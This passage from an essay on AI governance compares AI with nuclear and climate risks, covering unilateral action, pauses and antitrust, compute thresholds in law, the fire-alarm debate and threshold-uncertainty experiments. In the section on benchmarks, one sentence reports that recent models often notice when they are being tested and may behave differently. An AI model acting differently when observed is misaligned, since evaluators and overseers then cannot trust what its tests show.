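One remedy is for each person to treat the others' restraint as evidence. Someone who is alone in thinking an action is safe should suspect a mistake, and the more people have held back, the stronger that suspicion should be. Another remedy is to vote and abide by the result, as Fermi did, but only three people were in that discussion, and the French were not among them. American biologists did better in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The moratorium held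 until guidelines were agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But it lasted only months, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet.

A blog post called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes a more favorable view of people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such people may have done more good than harm over history, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a good project needs everyone's consent, the chance that some overly pessimistic person blocks it rises with the number who must agree. A chip supply chain with several irreplaceable companies is open to such vetoes, which is a weakness or a safety feature depending on what one thinks of the chips' use.

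### How many can decide

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and billions of people burn fossil fuels. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, counts a handful of leading AI developers and "a dozen or two" states that matter. The author thinks this might make AI the more tractable problem, at least for now.

Development of the most advanced AI is very concentrated. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and depend on chips from the narrow supply described earlier, which inspectors could in principle count. Few other companies can afford to compete. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

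AI is spreading quickly beyond the leading companies. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public models by some months, or by longer if one counts the stronger models that leading companies have not released. American firms are adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) cites a congressional report that gives Airbnb and DoorDash as examples and warns that removing the models later would take years.

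Both trends can continue at once, because the newest capability stays expensive while any given capability gets cheaper. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 36,000 chips to train this year would take 6,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. A few companies may therefore always be first to reach a dangerous capability, but others will reach it after a limited time.

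During that time a few decisions could still prevent the danger, but afterwards people would need to be able to cope with it. The climate essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, who argue that controlling which systems get built "becomes less feasible as the number of developers of advanced AI grows". They want societies to adapt as well, so that dangerous systems do less damage. Barrett expects countries to respond similarly to bioterrorism, another weakest-link problem. No country can count on all the others to prevent an attack, so each is likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

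### What private ownership changes

Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments own, the leading AI models belong to companies. Universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, gives these figures in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* and argues that private control shortens the time between research and product and ties both to profit. Private control also creates several decision-makers within one country. International organisations are built for states, so the companies whose decisions matter most are usually not represented in them.

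No single company controls everything that a shutdown might require. A developer can withdraw its model, a cloud provider can cut off the machines that run it, and a hospital or power grid can switch to a backup. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nobody has authority over all of these organizations, and proposes a public register where each would file in advance what it would do in a given emergency. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. Such a policy makes safety a weakest-link good, because one careless developer can release the others from their promises.

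Chesterman calls it a tragedy that the actors with the most power over AI are the least inclined to regulate it, while those who most want regulation can do little to bring it about. Companies have the power but profit from releasing stronger models. States have legal powers but fear that strict rules would send the industry elsewhere. Smaller countries mostly have to accept rules that others make.

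This describes the incentives well, but the split is less tidy in practice. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but it has a great deal of leverage because ASML's machines are indispensable. It has refused to let the company sell its most advanced ones to China, though it did so under American pressure, which supports Chesterman's view of small states. Some companies have also shown interest in restraint, as Anthropic did by delaying its next model. Chesterman suspects that large companies ask for regulation partly in the hope of friendly rules that raise their competitors' costs. That may be true, but such rules could still reduce the danger.

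Companies that want to hold back together face an antitrust problem. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

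American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers will probably struggle to prove such an agreement from public statements alone, because rivals can reach the same opinion independently. An explicit pact to pause would be riskier for the companies, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the defence that competition would endanger public safety.

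So a company may safely stop alone. In Anthropic's case, the forecasters estimated that this delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A joint stop could achieve much more, but it might be illegal. Companies can lawfully ask Congress to order or permit a pause, since the courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

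### Could governments take over?

If the companies can't or won't stop, a government could take the decision away from them. The United States did this with the atomic bomb. The Army ran the wartime project, with firms such as DuPont as contractors, and in 1946 Congress made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country.

The US government paid for the atomic bomb from the beginning and was its only customer. AI companies have private investors, more than a billion users and staff who could resign. An American president would also need a legal basis to intervene. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so.

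Governments have other ways to take control, though. In June 2026 the United States kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days without owning the company. China curbed its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, which Chesterman estimates erased trillions of dollars in share value. Private ownership need not be a permanent barrier, at least where a government is frightened enough to accept the losses.

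Whether a takeover would make a halt more likely depends on what the government wants. Suppose eight companies in two countries each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead with something dangerous. The chance that at least one does is 57%. If each country's government took over its companies and was as cautious as a single company, there would be only two decision-makers and the chance would fall to 19%. But if rivalry made each government 35% likely to go ahead, the chance would be 58%, about the same as without the takeovers.

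The nuclear record gives some reason to worry about this. State control kept private companies from making their own bombs, but according to Asterisk, the American and Soviet governments still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. State control also failed to keep the technology secret. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and he expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate even under the same security. A government that took over its leading AI developer might therefore have little time before rivals caught up, and it could not withdraw the open-weight models that other people already had.

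## Recognising a threshold before it is crossed

A government that can halt AI development still has to decide when to do it. The usual answer is to act before AI becomes too dangerous, but "too dangerous" can mean past a threshold or past an agreed limit. A threshold is a level beyond which the outcome changes abruptly, regardless of where people believe that level lies. An agreed limit is a number people choose as the point at which to act. For example, the load that would make a bridge collapse is a threshold, while a sign banning lorries over 10 tonnes states an agreed limit. Engineers set the limit well below the load they expect to break the bridge, so the sign protects drivers even if the estimate is somewhat wrong.

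The margin they need depends on how well they know the threshold, and here the nuclear, climate and AI cases differ a great deal.

### What people can know in advance

Physicists could work out roughly how big a reactor had to be before anyone built one. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, recalled Fermi deriving an equation for the critical size of a sphere at a blackboard, in an account quoted by Argonne National Laboratory. The team measured the numbers it needed in about thirty smaller piles that could not go critical. Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, calls the first reactor "a quantitative experiment" in which Fermi decided on every cautious step and measurement.

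Climate scientists know what to measure but not where the thresholds are. Greenland's ice sheet probably has a tipping point, a level of warming beyond which it would go on shrinking even if the temperature stopped rising. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster. A review in *Science* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) put this threshold at about 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 0.8 to 3 °C. The world has already warmed by more than 0.8 °C, so it may have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing. The ice would take a thousand years or more to melt.

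A system near a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, and researchers look for this slowing in climate records. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) tried the method on the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. The predicted date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065, depending on the data and assumptions they used.

For AI, researchers disagree even about what to measure. One candidate is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that loss falls predictably as developers add data and compute, but that particular abilities can appear suddenly. Loss therefore gives little warning of when a model will be able to do something dangerous.

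Some of this suddenness comes from how people score tests, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95% and then to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60% and then to 90%. Someone who measured single steps would see steady progress and could predict the jump. But a cyberattack may need every step to work, so the jump can still be what matters for safety.

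Tests also become less useful as AI improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. At that point, the test can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Recent models also often notice when somebody is testing them, and may behave differently.

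### How plain the nuclear thresholds were

The nuclear thresholds look clearer now than they did in 1939. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute devoted to AI risk, argued in 2017 that even leading experts fail to see a breakthrough coming. One of his examples was Fermi, who ran the first sustained nuclear chain reaction in 1942 but, according to Yudkowsky, had been 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain one.

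Fermi's 10% estimate of the chance of a chain reaction comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), which his wife and a colleague edited from tapes made around 1960. Fermi had dismissed the idea with "Nuts!", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi pressed him for a number, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a book about AI risk, retells the exchange, but the story rests on Szilard's memory some twenty years later.

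Historians confirm Fermi's doubt but not the number. Weart writes that Fermi soon concluded that a uranium explosion would never happen, because each fission seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons. Yet a news release of 24 February 1939 quoted Fermi as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. By mid-March his group had found about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look just about achievable. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, adds that Fermi took about two more years to believe that anyone could build a bomb.

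Fermi was doubtful for a few weeks, before he had the main evidence, and then changed his mind. His story supports Yudkowsky's claim that a leading expert can misjudge what is about to happen. It gives weaker support to the idea that there is no useful warning, because the experiments of March 1939 provided one more than three years before the reactor ran.

The calculations could be badly wrong too. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235 would go critical. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. They had guessed how readily fast neutrons split a nucleus, because nobody had measured it. Their mistake helped persuade the British government that a bomb was practical.

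### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Fermi approached criticality in small steps, but physicists could not do the same with the worst outcome they considered during the war. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division and was among the physicists who examined and rejected the idea.

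Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a report of 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse, and loses it because electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The report therefore compares the two rates:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

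The fire could spread only if the safety factor fell below 1. Where the physicists lacked a measurement, they chose the most dangerous value they could justify, such as assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even then, the lowest safety factor was about 1.6, at a temperature of over 100 billion degrees. The particles from the reactions travel some way before they give up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, compared with about one kilogram in the Hiroshima bomb.

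Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a report's conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The report also called for more work, because the argument was complicated and few experiments supported it.

Some accounts describe an agreed limit on the risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, according to which Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. The surviving calculation compares rates of energy and does not produce a probability, so it is hard to see how anyone could have checked it against that limit.

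People arguing about whether to slow AI have cited the episode as a precedent for scientists gambling with everyone's lives. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* objects that the physicists weren't unsure whether everybody would die when they carried out the test, since calculations had already ruled out Teller's idea. This is right about the physics, but calculations can rest on wrong assumptions. The designers of Castle Bravo expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play almost no part in the reaction. The ignition calculation was more trustworthy because the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger at each uncertain point and still found a margin of safety. AI researchers can't yet do anything similar because they have no equation for calculating the danger under worst-case assumptions.

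### Lines that people negotiated

Nuclear history also includes boundaries that physics did not determine. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology came out of political, legal and technical negotiation, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where it lay. Röhrlich therefore disagrees with the view, sometimes expressed, that nuclear technology has a clear boundary which AI lacks.

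In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Canada rejected the distinction and cut off its nuclear aid. It is also hard to set a threshold for uranium enrichment. Inspectors class uranium as highly enriched once it contains 20% uranium-235, and bombs generally use about 90%, but reaching 20% takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%.

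Governments therefore do not need a natural boundary to agree on a line. Röhrlich notes that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof. A line for AI could be just as arbitrary and still useful, as long as countries accepted it in time.

### The fire alarm argument

Governments might put off agreeing on a threshold because they expect the danger to become obvious. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that it will not. He predicted that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

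Yudkowsky starts his account of what an alarm does with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people dislike looking frightened, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm, he argues, gets them to leave by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it is acceptable to leave, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

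Yudkowsky gives several reasons why no event will clearly signal that AGI is near. Researchers judge how far away it is by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and their work will always feel hard. When a machine passes a milestone, observers can conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned something about computers, but they also learned that chess does not require general intelligence. Forecasts are not much help either. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but the figure was 121 years when the question was about automating every occupation. Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for an unmistakable sign will wait until it is too late.

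Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment makes people slow to respond to danger, but thinks it poorly explains how fire alarms work, because people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. If people ignore alarms this often, nobody who hears one can be sure that the others think it is time to leave, so alarms can't create common knowledge very reliably.

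Grace suggests that an alarm may help in a more modest way, by giving a cautious person something objective to point to. Someone who gets up because they smell smoke is relying on their own judgement, which others may mock, whereas getting up because of an alarm is easier to defend. More importantly, she thinks people usually escape danger without an alarm. Evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few people speak up early and accept the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. This still happens when people are being observed, but more slowly.

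Her evidence about alarms is informal and includes videos and a month of tweets. It is enough to show that alarms don't reliably overcome group paralysis, but Yudkowsky's prediction about AGI doesn't depend on how real alarms work. They mainly disagree about whether people's understanding will stay much the same until the end or improve along the way.

### The milestones since then

Since 2017, AI has passed several tests once treated as milestones. At a conference shortly before he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader needs common sense to know what "it" means. The prediction held, but AI reached about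 90% in 2019, less than a year after the two years ended.

Later predictions were less accurate. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in a test called FrontierMath to "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. OpenAI announced that result about six weeks after the test came out. In 2025 Jones and Bergen ran a version of Turing's imitation game, in which people chatted with a human and a machine for five minutes and then said which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

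None of these results settled the argument about danger. Each time, sceptics could say that the test had measured something narrower than intelligence, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. ChatGPT probably came closest to an alarm, because hundreds of millions of people used it and knew that others did too. It created something like common knowledge that AI had become capable, but not that AI was dangerous.

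But people's views changed. Röhrlich writes that calls for international control of AI increased after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and that hundreds of experts signed a statement putting the risk on a level with nuclear war. In a 2023 survey that Grace led, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Governments also began to pass laws on AI.

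This is closer to Grace's picture of how concern grows, though it also supports Yudkowsky's narrower claim that no single event would produce agreement. Gradual concern could work well if people have decades, but if several years of AI progress happen in a few months, the danger could arrive before the discussion has finished. Agreeing on a limit in advance lets people have some of that discussion earlier.

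### How 2 °C became the limit

The best-known agreed limit in climate policy, 2 °C of warming, does not mark a known threshold. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He called his method of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory".

In 1995 scientific advisers to the German government made the reasoning more exact. They took the highest global average temperature of the last warm period between ice ages, which they put at 16.1 °C, and added half a degree. This limit of 16.6 °C was about 2 °C above the pre-industrial average. European environment ministers adopted the 2 °C limit in 1996, and a United Nations climate conference did so in 2010. Small island states feared they would not survive 2 °C of warming, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep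 warming "well below" that level while trying to limit it to 1.5 °C.

Knutti and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Nature Geoscience* that no scientific assessment had ever clearly defended 2 °C of warming as a safe level. Advisers chose it partly by looking at past climates, and governments kept it partly because it was simple and they could agree on it. Some climate tipping points may lie below 2 °C.

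The number has still been useful, because scientists can translate it into emissions. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 °C, so emitting 40 billion tonnes a year adds half a degree in about 28 years. Governments can use this to estimate how much coal the world can burn before reaching the limit. The relation between emissions and temperature changes little from year to year, so the calculation does not go out of date quickly.

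### Compute limits in law

Lawmakers have tried to give AI a comparable number by counting the calculations used in training. For a typical language model, developers estimate this with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words the model trains on. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

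| Rule | Line | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers had to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents |

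The Llama model is above the European threshold and below the American ones. None of these rules prohibits training a larger model, and nobody claims that danger begins at exactly 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows how much it will use before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures an input. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A 10²⁶ threshold would therefore miss some models that were among the most capable in the world when released. The pseudonymous backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes post-training,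 and calls it really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

The statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more. The European threshold is ten times lower and might still cover many of the others. But any fixed threshold becomes a less reliable guide to what models can do as algorithms improve. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. The climate equivalent would be a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted one year causing six times as much warming as a tonne emitted the year before.

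Lawmakers can lower the threshold as abilities become cheaper to develop, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do so without a new law. But a lower threshold covers more developers, including many whose models are no longer near the frontier. A threshold that moves with the frontier would miss older abilities as they become cheap, even if they are dangerous.

A limit could instead apply to what the training achieves, as Pachocki's limits on loss would. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They could not use better algorithms to avoid such a limit, because better algorithms lower the loss too. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures, but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss is measured after pretraining, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which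 models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore keep to a limit on loss while making its models much more capable.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic has set itself a limit closer to the danger it worries about. Its safety policy includes a "threshold" for AI that speeds up AI research, though this is an agreed limit, since the company chose where to put it. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

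Observation had become a weak guide to whether a threshold was near. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed also tracking the share of research that AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute. None of these can be converted directly into an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Even METR's November estimate depended on ambiguous evidence.

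Kolt and colleagues argue for acting on expectation because, by the time regulators have proof of a fast-spreading danger, it may be too late to do much about it. If a harm doubles every month, waiting three months makes it eight times as large, while three months of early precautions are only three times the burden of one month. Kolt and colleagues compare early action to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone has complete information. They would let regulators act on the interim results of a safety test.

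The argument is strong if the harm grows like that, but sceptics of an intelligence explosion dispute forecasts of fast-growing harm, and if they are right, early action may give up benefits for nothing. A company that acts on its own expectations is also hard to check. It could declare too late that a threshold has been met, to avoid the duties that follow, or too early, to impress investors with how advanced its models are. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose more risks rather than fewer. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk teams, which would let them compare its forecasts with the internal data.

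## How uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation

Several AI developers might all believe that some level of capability would be disastrous for all of them and still carry on towards it, each hoping that the others will hold back instead. Economists have studied the climate version of this problem using mathematical models and experiments in which students played for money. They found that a group facing a shared danger can cooperate to avoid it if everyone knows where the threshold is. If its location is uncertain, cooperation can collapse, even when nobody doubts that crossing it would be terrible.

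Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, explains how the threat of crossing a known threshold can enforce a climate agreement. Countries trying to slow gradual warming are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by leaving the cuts to others. With a known threshold, if the others are cutting just enough to avoid crossing it, a country that does less than its share causes a catastrophe that it suffers too. When that loss is much larger than the saving, each country does best to do its share as long as it expects the others to do theirs, which makes the problem a coordination game.

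Doing nothing is also stable, because no country can keep the world safe alone. Countries therefore need a way to settle on the better outcome. Barrett uses this to explain the result of an experiment that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. They put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, players chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below €120, each player had a 90% chance of losing everything they had left. Only half of the ten groups reached €120, although €20 from each player would have been enough. The players could not communicate. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar game in which players could propose a total for the group to aim at, and all ten groups reached €120. That game also replaced the 90% chance of losing everything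 with a guaranteed loss of 90%, so communication may not explain the whole difference.

### How much doubt is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty about a threshold a group can tolerate and still cooperate. In their game, each of ten players can buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. Each player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and stand for ordinary emission cuts. The other ten cost €1 each and stand for an expensive technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever bought it. If the group buys fewer chips than the threshold, every player loses €15.

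Without the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip brings the group €0.50 but returns only €0.05 to the player who spent €0.10 on it.

Each player starts with €11 to spend. If the threshold is exactly 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each, a tenth player who also buys 15 finishes with €12.50. Buying none would leave the tenth player with €17.75, but the group would miss the threshold, and the €15 loss would reduce that to €2.75. The tenth player therefore does better by buying the chips.

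Finally, suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between a lowest value, Qmin, and a highest value, Qmax, and that the group is buying Qmax chips, enough to be safe whatever happens. Let X be each player's loss in a disaster, cB the price of an expensive chip and b the return on a chip to the player who buys it. A player who buys one expensive chip fewer saves cB − b, but raises the chance of disaster by 1 / (Qmax − Qmin). The player will keep buying only if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

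X / (Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB − b

Rearranging this gives the widest range at which cooperation can hold:

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X / (cB − b) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

If the range is 10 chips wide, one missing chip adds 10 percentage points to the risk. That costs the player €1.50 on average, more than the €0.95 saved. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average cost is only €0.75, so the player gains by not buying the chip. The same calculation applies to every expensive chip, so self-interested players would buy none of them. That leaves the group with at most 100 chips, too few to affect the risk, so the cheap chips aren't worth buying either. The group as a whole does much worse, because the first missing chip costs the ten players a total of €7.50 on average and saves them only €0.50.

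### What the students did

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, with ten groups of ten in each of five versions of the game. The expected threshold was 150 in every version. Each student first made a non-binding proposal for the group's total and a non-binding pledge of chips. Then everyone bought chips at the same time. Where the threshold was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel set it at the end. The instructions did not mention climate change.

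| Threshold | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought by a group | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain, and the other 6 had a chance of 30 to 80% | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain, though one had a 7% chance | 77 | 18% |

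Cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, and the predicted breakdown point was 15.8. Success in each of the first two versions differed significantly from success in each of the last three, but the first two did not differ significantly from each other.

As the range widened, the students' average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while their average purchase fell by half. Most students who knew the threshold said they had pledged to show what they would do. With a range of 100 to 200, two-thirds said they had pledged to get others to buy more.

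The theory correctly predicted when groups would fail but underestimated how much they would contribute. It predicted that nobody would buy chips once the range was too wide, but many students bought their ten cheap ones. Each group also played for real only once and for small sums, so the experiment is better evidence that a dividing line exists than of where it would lie in the real world.

The figure of 15.8 depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, it would be 100, and even the widest range in the table would just allow cooperation. Dannenberg and colleagues cite the economist Michael McBride, who found that more uncertainty about a threshold can increase contributions when success is valuable enough. Barrett and Dannenberg mention an estimate that puts the threshold for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Whether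 that range is too wide for cooperation depends on how the loss compares with the cost of avoiding it.

### Doubt about the damage and doubt about the odds

People also disagree about how bad a disaster would be, but this matters much less. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had earlier run four versions of the game with 400 students. (The later study reused two of these versions, the fixed threshold of 150 and the range of 100 to 200, so the two experiments are not independent.) In one version, the threshold was fixed at 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided disaster. When the threshold was uncertain too, even the best group had only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster.

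This is because the average loss is still €15, and a player who stops short of a fixed threshold is still certain to trigger a loss. When the threshold's location is uncertain, each missing chip adds only a little risk.

Players in these games knew the odds of each possible threshold, but Dannenberg and colleagues hid them. In one version, they had a student in another room spread 50 balls over a blank grid in any pattern, without telling the student why. The pattern set the odds, which neither the players nor the experimenters knew during the game. Contributions were especially low and erratic in versions like this. AI is closer to this case than to the spinning wheel, because there are no agreed odds for where the danger begins.

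### Whether a warning can help

Scientists might narrow the range of possible thresholds as a danger approaches, but by then a group may have got used to doing too little. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They played in groups of six for ten rounds, with $40 each, much as in the earlier German games. Ten groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, and without notice, ten of those groups learned that the range had narrowed to $84–$156, and another ten that it had narrowed to $108–$132.

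The computer drew the uncertain thresholds at random, so Hurlstone and colleagues compared the groups by whether they had paid in at least $120. They also calculated each group's chance of having paid enough, given its range of possible thresholds.

| What the groups knew | Paid in at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold certain | 90% | 90% |
| Uncertain throughout | 30% | 42% |
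| Vague warning halfway | 40% | 38% |
| Precise warning halfway | 70% | 61% |

On both measures, certainty did significantly better than uncertainty throughout, but neither warning did. The rise from 30% to 70% could be luck (p = 0.18), since it is the difference between three groups and seven. There is better evidence that the precise warning changed behaviour. In the last five rounds, groups that received it paid in significantly more than groups that received no warning, while the vague warning made no significant difference.

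Even with the precise warning, groups faced a good deal of risk. A group could guarantee safety by paying in $132, or $22 each, but only two of the ten did. The average was $124.20, close to the $124.71 that the theory predicts for self-interested players. For groups that stayed uncertain throughout, the theory predicts about $11, but they paid in $101. People who can watch each other over ten rounds seem to cooperate far more than self-interest requires, so "collapse" describes the one-round games better than this one.

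Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning may need to place the threshold to within 10% to 30%. The 10% figure fits their own game, where the precise range ran 10% either side of the middle. In the earlier game, a range of 145 to 155 was only about 3% either side, and 140 to 160, about 7% either side, was already too wide for cooperation. A percentage from one game therefore can't be applied to another, let alone to the climate or AI.

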